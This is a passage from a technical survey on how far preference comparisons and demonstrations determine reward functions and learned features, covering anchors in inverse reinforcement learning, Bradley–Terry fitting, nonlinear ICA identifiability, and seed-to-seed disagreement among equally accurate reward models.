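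Some quantities pass this test. Starting from A, always staying beats always going by 5.26, whether we use the true reward or the raw log-probabilities as the reward. So we don't need an anchor to compare policies in the original environment. But if the environment changes so that going from A leaves the agent at A, staying beats going by 10 under the true reward and by only 5.6 under the log-probabilities.

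Economists have worked out some of the intermediate cases. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that a normalisation does not distort predictions of how a single agent would respond to a known amount added to its profits, such as a fixed subsidy. With several competing firms, such predictions can fail because they also depend on baseline payoffs that the data do not determine.

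An anchor can also come from data. In another GenPQR experiment, a second dataset recorded states and average outcomes but not actions, which fixed the average reward in each state. With 5,000 trajectories of this data, the mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used only the (correct) zero-reward anchor.

Statistical precision is a separate matter, and it is still possible with flexible learners. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus construct confidence intervals for quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. Errors in a neural network's estimate of the expert's policy would normally bias the estimates of these quantities. The method adds a correction that cancels this bias to first order, leaving mostly squares and products of errors. With 10,000 trajectories,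 for example, two errors of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025, which is small compared with sampling noise on the order of 0.01.

These intervals account for sampling error in a model where the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability and the densities of states and transitions are also bounded away from zero. The theory therefore assumes that nothing relevant lies outside the support of the data distribution.

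The recovered reward also depends on the assumed model of the expert. Suppose the expert in the two-state environment is Boltzmann-rational, so that it leaves A 27% of the time and B half the time. Even with the correct anchor, GenPQR would recover rewards of −4.42 for leaving A and 3.42 for leaving B, because it assumes maximum causal entropy. The true rewards are −1 and 0. The recovered reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly but wrongly makes leaving B look valuable.

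### Comparisons when every response is new

For a fixed list of items, identifying the scores requires a connected comparison graph, which has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that raters have compared. Unlimited noisy judgments give the gap in score along each line, and adding up the gaps along a path gives the difference between any two items on it. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own undetermined constant. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) explains that finite data require a stricter condition: the graph must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other.

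Chatbot comparisons split the graph into one piece per prompt, which produces the constant $C(x)$. The same constant appears when developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that if the trained model can represent the optimal policy, the reward implied by that policy matches the true reward up to a constant for each prompt.

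The graph usually splits into even more disconnected pieces, because each response appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where people made 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but a typical reward-modelling dataset has only $N/2$. For 100,000 responses, that is 50,000 comparisons instead of the roughly one million needed in theory.

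A table of separate scores would be useless here because each gap would depend on a single judgment, and the best-fitting gap after one win is infinite. A network can do better because it computes every score from shared features, so a judgment about two recipes also affects the scores of other recipes. Kaufmann and colleagues credit the smoothness of neural networks with keeping the learned gaps finite and meaningful. They also point out that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing in the data supports a comparison between a poem and a program, even though the network scores both.

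Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model can recover the true reward up to a constant in this sparse setting. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for each prompt and response. The assumption fails if the embedding omits something raters care about, such as whether a citation is real. Whether training reliably finds the right features is a question for representation learning theory.

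Their guarantee is also much weaker than it sounds. Ignoring logarithms, the error bound shrinks like

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the length of the embedding, $\beta$ measures how smooth the preference probabilities are and $\alpha$ is another regularity constant. The embeddings of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 numbers. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is about −0.001, and halving the bound would take around $10^{308}$ times as much data. Reward models obviously learn faster than that in practice, presumably because real preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions in a complicated way. But in that case the success comes from structure that the theorem doesn't assume.

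Clear-cut preferences make it easier to choose the best response but harder to estimate how much better it is. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) bound how much a policy loses by following a neural reward model, and their bound is tighter when raters' preferences for the best action are far from 50–50. This makes sense because a moderate error won't reverse a large gap between two responses' rewards. But the size of that gap is harder to estimate when nearly everyone agrees, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

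### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no reward function explains the raters' choices, training with unlimited data finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often the dataset compares them.

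The result therefore depends on which comparisons developers collect. Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives the three responses equal rewards. If it contains only A against B and B against C, the best-fitting model puts A one point above B and B one point above C. It then predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time, but they actually do so 27% of the time.

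Pukdee and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data. They altered the preference probabilities so that no reward could produce them, but kept the closest reward the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the network recovered that closest reward roughly as well as it did from unaltered data. But its predicted preference probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

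A good Bradley–Terry fit doesn't show that the reward measures anything people value, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, the model always holds, with reward

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of producing $y$ as a chosen and as a rejected response. This reward depends on how someone assembled the pairs.

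*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies best-of-$N$ data, a common case. Suppose a perfect judge picks the best of four responses, and the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same model. The formula then gives $\log 4 + 3\log F$, where $F$ is the fraction of the model's responses that are worse. A response at the 90th percentile scores 1.8 points above the median, and the median scores 4.8 points above the 10th percentile, whatever the true gaps are. The order is right, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order to select good responses. But choosing between a safe action and a gamble also requires the right gap sizes.

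A more flexible model of the raters can fit the data better but leaves more undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the amount of noise vary from response to response. Doubling every reward and every noise level then leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons no longer determine the scale of the rewards. To determine it, the paper also collects judgments of whether individual responses exceed two fixed quality thresholds.

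### How a good fit can hide the wrong reward

Even an almost perfect fit can leave the reward function undetermined. Suppose the reward is $a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}$, and in every training pair the two responses differ by the same amount in quality as in length. If that difference is $d$, the gap in reward is $(a+b)d$, so every choice of $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 1$ gives the same preference probabilities, loss and accuracy on any held-out data with this property.

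Now take a pair in which the first response is 1 unit worse in quality and 3 units longer.

| Reward | Gap | Predicted chance of preferring the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only ($a=1$, $b=0$) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Half and half ($a=b=0.5$) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Length only ($a=0$, $b=1$) | 3 | 0.95 |

The undetermined direction here is quality minus length. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons identify only the combinations of a linear reward's parameters that change the difference in reward within some pair. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* makes a similar point for neural networks. If a small change to the weights leaves the predicted difference in reward the same for every compared pair, the comparisons contain no information about that change.

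Real data would contain exceptions to this pattern. Suppose that in 1% of pairs, one response is 1 unit better in quality and 1 unit shorter than the other, and that raters care only about quality, so they prefer the better response 73% of the time. Unlimited data would now identify both $a$ and $b$. But the length-only reward is wrong only on these pairs, so its average loss is only about 0.005 nats higher than the quality-only reward's, and its accuracy is about 0.5 percentage points lower. The half-and-half reward's average loss is only 0.001 nats higher than the quality-only reward's, and it still ranks the pair in the table incorrectly.

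An ordinary held-out test could easily miss this. If the ordinary pairs also differ by 1 unit, the best possible accuracy is 73%, and a test on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, twice the accuracy gap between the quality-only and length-only rewards. Comparing the two models on just the 20 or so pairs where they disagree would distinguish them better, but a developer who has trained only one model can't make that comparison.

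Pukdee and colleagues define the connectivity degree, which measures this danger for any class of reward functions. For two functions in the class, take the ratio of their disagreement on the training pairs to their disagreement on the test responses. The connectivity degree is the lowest such ratio over all pairs of functions. It is zero in the original quality–length data. With the 1% of exceptions it is positive but small, since the length-only reward has a root-mean-square error of only 0.2 in the gaps it assigns to training pairs but an error of 4 on the pair in the table.

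They also estimated connectivity for four public preference datasets, trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each, and tested all four rewards on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The reward trained on UltraFeedback was 82% accurate. Of the other three datasets, SHP had by far the highest connectivity to the test data, and its reward was 78% accurate. The rewards trained on two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, were 74% and 75% accurate. This fits the theory, but four datasets is a small sample, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people.

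One response to the ambiguity is to keep every reward that fits nearly as well as the best one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) does this for a general class of functions, which can include neural networks. Its algorithm finds the highest log-likelihood any reward achieves and keeps all rewards whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of it. It then scores each policy under the reward in the set that is least favourable to that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score. Scores are measured relative to a reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the quality–length example with 1,000 pairs, the half-and-half reward's log-likelihood is on average only about 1.1 below the true reward's, so a margin of 2 would usually keep both.

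Given enough data, the resulting policy provably performs nearly as well as any target policy that the comparisons cover well. Coverage again means that a reward that is accurate on the training pairs can't be far off on the target policy's behaviour. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that some such condition is necessary. They also note that finding the best policy for the worst-case reward is computationally hard in general, and suggest a relaxation that replaces the strict margin with a penalty.

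## What nonlinear ICA shows about recovering hidden features

Sun and colleagues' guarantee for neural reward models assumes that the network starts with features that capture what raters care about. The most developed theory of when data determine such features comes from independent component analysis (ICA). ICA treats observations as mixtures of hidden variables, called sources, and tries to recover them, mainly by assuming that the sources are statistically independent.

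### Linear mixtures

The usual example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings are $x = As$, where $s$ contains the voices and $A$ is an unknown matrix of weights. ICA estimates a matrix that turns the recordings back into independent signals.

Signals that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 are easy to find, but any rotation of them also has both properties. ICA therefore works only if independence, a stronger requirement than zero correlation, rules out the wrong rotations.

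With Gaussian sources it doesn't. Two independent standard Gaussians have the joint density

$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating by 45 degrees gives $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and these are also independent standard Gaussians. No amount of data would show which pair is the real one.

The rotation can be detected when the sources are not Gaussian. If each source is uniform between −1 and 1, the data fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation the square stands on one corner, so when one coordinate is at its maximum the other must be zero. The rotated signals are uncorrelated but dependent, so ICA can reject them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) credits Comon with proving in 1994 that linear ICA is identifiable.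 If at most one source is Gaussian, only the order of the sources and their scale (including the sign) remain unknown.

### Why nonlinear mixtures are harder

Now let the observations be $x = f(s)$, where $f$ can be any smooth, invertible function. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is then almost useless for recovering $s$. For any two variables, they constructed a function of both that is independent of the first.

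Height and weight make a good example. Replace each person's weight with a percentile among people of the same height:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

This percentile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile together determine weight, so the transformation loses no information. Height is therefore a hidden source by the independence criterion. But the same argument with height and weight swapped makes weight a hidden source too.

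When the mixing is nonlinear, non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the sources, because a suitable stretching function can turn any continuous variable into a standard Gaussian. Stretching two independent sources this way and then rotating the results by 45 degrees produces two new signals that are also independent, but each is a blend of both sources. This ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

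### Adding an observed variable

Hyvärinen and colleagues get around the problem with an auxiliary variable $u$, which is something observed alongside $x$. It could be the time, the recent past of a signal, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. The sources must depend on $u$ but be independent of each other once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u).$$

Suppose two independent Gaussian voices both have variance 1 for the first minute of a recording. In the second minute, the first speaker gets louder, raising that voice's variance to 4. Rotating the two signals by 45 degrees gives signals that are independent in the first minute but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, so we can reject the rotation. If both speakers had become louder by the same amount, the rotated signals would have stayed independent throughout, and we could not have rejected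 it.

Ruling out every nonlinear blend requires much more variation than this. For $n$ sources, the theorem requires at least $2n+1$ values of $u$ (21 time segments for ten sources), and the slopes and curvatures of the sources' log-densities must change between them in linearly independent ways. The changes also can't be too simple. Gaussian sources don't qualify if only their mean and variance change. For simple cases like the two voices, a weaker theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear mixture of functions of the sources, such as their squares.

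The network is trained as an ordinary classifier to tell whether an observation is paired with its true value of $u$ or a randomly chosen one. Its output must be a sum of terms that each combine $u$ with a single learned feature. With unlimited data, those features are the true sources, up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. For example, a recovered feature might be the logarithm of a source, but it can't mix two sources.

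Narrowing the ambiguity in the recovered features to reordering, rescaling and a shift requires further assumptions. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) proves this result, which it calls strong identifiability, for a family of models in which features can't be negative, or in which the model also uses their squares. Weak identifiability allows any linear transformation of the features, which is often good enough for classification because a linear classifier can adjust its weights to compensate.

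Choosing $u$ is the difficult part in practice. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that a variable computed from $x$ itself will violate the independence assumption. The length of a response would therefore be a poor auxiliary variable for learning its features.

### Restricting the mixture instead

One can also do without an auxiliary variable by restricting the mixing function. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, assume that the hidden variables come from a mixture of Gaussians, so they form clusters, and that the mixing function is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network. The observations then determine the distribution of the hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a shift.

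The mixing function mustn't fold too much of the space onto itself. The absolute value function folds too much, so hidden clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 produce the same observations as clusters at −2, 1 and 3. If the variables are also independent within each cluster and their variances change by different factors between two of the clusters, the data determine the variables up to reordering, rescaling and shifts. Cluster membership has the same role as $u$ here, but it is unobserved. With a single Gaussian cluster, the data determine a continuous, invertible mixing function only up to a rotation, as with the Gaussian voices.

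Kivva and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the theorem fails if either restriction is dropped. They also point out that using a ReLU network to fit the data doesn't make the real mixing process piecewise affine.

### How much data this takes

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, estimates how many examples the auxiliary-variable method needs. To recover $d$ sources with error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the number is on the order of

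$$n = \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 \Delta}.$$

The error is 1 minus the average correlation between the recovered and true sources, and $\Delta$ is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions at any two values of $u$. Halving the error would take four times as much data, and doubling the number of sources would take roughly twice as much.

I wouldn't be possible to apply this formula everywhere that $\Delta$ is positive.

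When both speakers get louder by the same amount, $\Delta$ is positive, but the 45-degree rotation still fits perfectly, and each rotated signal has a correlation of only 0.71 with either voice. The formula therefore also requires $u$ to vary in enough different ways. It applies only near the optimal network and omits constants that depend on the network's size.

Jiang's simulations matched the predictions for the number of sources and $\Delta$, but extra data barely reduced the error. Even in a configuration that Jiang presents as progress, the error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.0014}$. At that rate, a thousand times as much data would reduce the error by about 1%, whereas the theory predicts a 97% reduction. Jiang attributes the gap to the difficulty of optimising a neural network in a finite number of steps.

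### Features learned by predicting labels

Reward models usually start out as language models, and a related theorem covers those directly. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study networks that predict a label $y$, such as the next token, using

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

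Here $f(x)$ is the network's representation of the input, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ numbers for each label. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form.

The proof is short. The denominator cancels when we compare two labels:

$$\log \frac{p(y_A \mid x)}{p(y_B \mid x)} = \big(g(y_A) - g(y_B)\big)^\top f(x).$$

This is one linear equation for the $M$ unknown numbers in $f(x)$. With $M$ pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent, we can solve for $f(x)$. Therefore, if two networks make identical predictions, a single invertible matrix relates their representations for every input.

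The diversity condition requires $M$ independent difference vectors, and therefore at least $M+1$ labels. A two-dimensional representation, for example, needs at least three. Language models easily have enough labels, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a representation with far fewer dimensions.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the condition fails. If two networks make identical predictions, the parts of their representations that affect the dot product must still match up to a linear transformation, but the other components "can be arbitrarily distorted".

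### Similar predictions from different features

Two separately trained networks almost never make identical predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. However small a KL divergence we choose, there are two networks whose predictions are at least that close but whose representations are far from linearly related.

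Their construction permutes the labels. Suppose a network classifies images of cats, dogs, trucks and cars using a two-dimensional representation. The label vectors have length 10 and point north, east, south and west, in that order. Each image's representation has length 1 and points the same way as its label. A second network swaps the directions for dogs and trucks, and moves the images along with them. For a picture of a cat, the two networks predict:

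| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99991 | 0.99991 |
| Dog | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| Truck | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| Car | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The KL divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, but no linear transformation can turn one representation into the other. The vectors for cats and trucks point in opposite directions in the first network and are at right angles in the second, and a linear transformation would keep opposite vectors opposite.

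The swap has little effect on the KL divergence because the divergence weights each label by its probability. The ratio of the probability of "dog" to that of "truck" differs greatly between the networks, but both networks assign almost no probability to either label. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

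Unlimited data would distinguish these networks, so the problem is underspecification rather than a failure of identifiability, although Kivva and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.

Something similar happens in real training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier with a two-dimensional representation on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The trucks ended up between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was just 0.55. This doesn't directly test the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which isn't small. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

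The paper defines another distance under which sufficiently close networks must have similar representations. It compares the log-probabilities of the labels, scaled by how much they vary, so an unlikely label can matter as much as a likely one. If two networks are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the dissimilarity of their $M$-dimensional representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. For a two-dimensional representation, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 4,096 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0001.

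Trained networks can be more alike than these bounds guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data, using 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. This suggests that the inductive bias of larger networks favours similar features, but the experiment used three-layer networks that classified points in a plane.

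*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between two networks' logits (the scores that go into the softmax). A small logit distance guarantees similar representations. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if every label has at least some minimum probability $\tau$:

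$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 128,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/128,000, so the multiplier is at least 70 million.

The paper also shows how many features a network can lose while keeping its accuracy. A teacher network learned to recognise bird species and attributes such as crest colour, and student networks then learned to copy its predictions. Students trained to minimise KL divergence identified 93% of species, slightly more than the teacher. But a linear classifier applied to their representations identified only 6% of the attributes, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% for random guessing. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, the classifier identified 72% to 75% of the attributes. However, matching logits may also make a student copy noise in the scores of unlikely labels.

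### Consequences for a reward model

Applying these theorems to reward models is an inference, not something that the papers prove. A reward model replaces the language model's many output scores with one,

$$r(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y),$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the representation of a prompt and response and $w$ contains the weights of the last layer. A preference is a prediction with two possible labels, one for each response being better. Their log-odds are

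$$w^\top\big(f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)\big).$$

Two labels give only one difference vector, so the diversity condition can hold only for a one-dimensional representation. For a 4,096-dimensional representation, exact preference probabilities give one equation, but the theorem needs 4,096. By Marconato and colleagues' argument, preferences constrain the component of the representation along $w$ and leave the other 4,095 components free.

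Preferences can determine the score itself fairly well on the support, even while leaving open which features produce it. Suppose two reward models always give preference probabilities between 10% and 90%. The multiplier in the KL bound is then 212 instead of 70 million. If their average KL divergence is 0.001 nats, the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps they assign to pairs is at most about 0.65 points.

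Those features matter once the inputs change, which is why the accuracy-scoring and citation-scoring networks can rank the training pairs the same way but score a false answer full of citations differently.

Also training the network to predict many other labels would constrain its features more tightly, but only on inputs the data cover. A network that satisfied the diversity condition could still extrapolate badly.

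Pretraining makes the problem less severe than counting equations suggests. The base model learned its features by predicting tokens from a large vocabulary, and brief training on comparisons may not change them much. If developers froze those features and trained only $w$, unlimited preferences would determine $w$, and therefore the score of every other input, whenever the differences $f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)$ spanned all 4,096 dimensions. However, ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features.

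Whether Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies also depends on the architecture. It could apply if the reward were a dot product between separate representations of the prompt and the response, because different responses could then supply the missing difference vectors. Standard reward models instead process the prompt and response together.

### Where the comparison with ICA breaks down

ICA is meant to recover the hidden sources, but reward learning needs only a correct score. Two reward models can have completely different features and still agree on every input they will ever receive. The ambiguity is then harmless, so a proof that preferences don't identify the features doesn't show that the reward will be wrong.

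Recovering the sources wouldn't guarantee a correct reward either. Even if a network had one feature that tracked only accuracy and another that tracked only citations, it would still need to learn how much each contributes to the reward, and comparisons can fail to determine that, as they did for quality and length.

The independence assumption also fits reward learning poorly, because a spurious feature is a problem precisely when it correlates with the feature that raters value. Khemakhem and colleagues partly address this by allowing the sources to depend on each other, as long as the auxiliary variable acts on each one separately. A method that uses these theorems to remove biases from reward models still has to find such a variable.

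## How far equally accurate reward models disagree

Researchers train one network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They check that the resulting models are equally accurate on held-out data, then measure how often the models disagree on a different kind of input. If the models behave differently there, the training procedure is underspecified.

### Where the test comes from

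D'Amour and colleagues used this test on models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and hospital records. They call the last step a stress test. They don't consider a wide spread of stress-test results sufficient evidence on its own, so they also check whether the differences between copies are larger than chance would produce and whether held-out accuracy predicts the results. If it does, a developer could find the good copies with an ordinary test.

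One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photos, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. Heavy pixelation reduced the average to 19.7% and raised the standard deviation to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. Changes in brightness reduced the average only to 60.7% and raised the standard deviation to 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on held-out photos had no clear relationship with its accuracy on the altered ones.

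They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The standard deviation of accuracy was still only about 0.2 points, but two copies gave different labels to 51% of the photos on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photos of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected, because the copies were only 26% accurate on ObjectNet and there are many ways to mislabel a photo. Still, models with nearly identical average accuracy can disagree about a large share of individual inputs.

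In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences whose wording settles the answer, but where a model might instead guess from stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. For each model, the team measured the correlation between its gender associations for various professions and the actual percentage of women in them. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and accuracy barely predicted it (rank correlation 0.08). Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so some of the variation came from pretraining. Reward models could inherit differences from their base models in the same way.

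### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the test on reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and the sample of text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every combination of task and size.

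Two of the tasks, TL;DR and Helpfulness, used human comparisons. The reward model scores summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR and a digital assistant's replies in Helpfulness. A third task, scoring whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, used labels for individual examples instead.

Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16. If they chose at random, they would agree about 6% of the time.

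| Task and size | Held-out accuracy, mean ± standard deviation | Same choice, shared pretraining seed | Same choice, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

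Reward models with different pretraining seeds made different choices 55% to 61% of the time, even though their accuracies were almost the same. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed made different choices 30% to 45% of the time.

These figures overstate the disagreement. With 16 responses, several may be almost equally good, so a tiny difference in scores can change which one ranks first. With only two responses to choose from, 3B models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 22% of TL;DR prompts and 19% of Helpfulness prompts.

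The other reward models rated the winner lower than the model that picked it did. For the 3B models on TL;DR, a randomly chosen summary had an average score of 0.67. The best of 64 had an average score of 2.88 from the model that picked it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 from models with a different one. So according to the different-seed models, selection achieved only 76% of the improvement that the selecting model's scores implied. This figure was 80% for the 220M models and 74% for the 770M models, so the problem didn't go away with scale. Larger models with the same pretraining seed agreed less often than smaller ones.

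Some of this shortfall would occur without distribution shift. Picking the highest of 64 imperfect scores favours summaries that the selecting model happens to overrate, and other models won't overrate all of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues studied disagreement under policy-induced shift by training a policy on TL;DR with reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

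The fall may also be partly due to the summaries becoming more alike. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's responses to a prompt more similar, and five nearly identical summaries are hard to rank consistently. This similarity can't explain why the pretraining seed mattered, though, because every pair of reward models ranked the same summaries.

### More recent models

The T5 experiments date from December 2023, and developers now usually build reward models on larger base models from families such as Llama and Qwen. Repeating the full experiment with one of these larger models would require pretraining it several times, which is very expensive. More recent studies have mostly varied the seed only after pretraining.

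Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward heads, which are versions of the final layer that outputs the score. They first trained one complete reward model, based on Google's Gemma-2B-it, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads. On each of four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point gap between two responses implies an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than constant offsets.

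This is weaker evidence of underspecification than it seems. The paper doesn't report each head's accuracy, so the heads may not have been equally good. They also may not have finished training. When the features are frozen, the loss normally has a single best setting for the final layer, and all ten heads should eventually reach it. But they trained for only 2,060 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so each weight could move by only about 0.02. Common initialization methods give weights of roughly that size in a layer this wide, so much of the disagreement could be left over from the heads' random starting points.

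*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is closer to the original test. It retrained a reward model with five seeds and evaluated it on the benchmark from *RewardBench 2* (2025). The overall score varied by about 0.011 between seeds, but the score on one part of the benchmark varied by 0.072. According to the paper, this is because judging subtle differences between responses is very sensitive to random initialisation. That part also has fewer questions than the whole benchmark, so its score would vary more in any case.

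Seeds also affect the policies that current training methods produce. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) retrained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured their agreement with Democratic positions. For Qwen3-8B, the typical variation between seeds was 0.033 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.064 after GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper suggests that GRPO adds randomness because it trains on responses sampled from the model. But GRPO didn't produce the most variation on Llama-3.1-8B, and direct training on comparisons produced less variation than supervised fine-tuning for all three models.

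*WinDOM* (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy between seeds. It trained a model to locate items on a computer screen, using an automatic check of the answer as the reward. Accuracy across three seeds differed by at most 0.9 points on the original kind of data, and by at most 0.6 and 0.4 points on two other benchmarks.

These results support the finding that equally trained models can differ more on some inputs than you would expect from their overall scores, though the size of the effect depends on the task. The studies don't test the strongest finding from T5, that the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed, because each used only one pretrained version of each base model.

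### When accuracy falls but the copies stay close

A drop in accuracy on new inputs doesn't show that retrained copies of a reward model would disagree. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model on English summaries and then on translations into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated, and 64.4% with both translated. The larger effect of translating responses is worrying for RLHF, because training the policy changes the responses that the reward model has to score. But the study tested only one reward model, so its results can't show whether other copies would have made the same mistakes.

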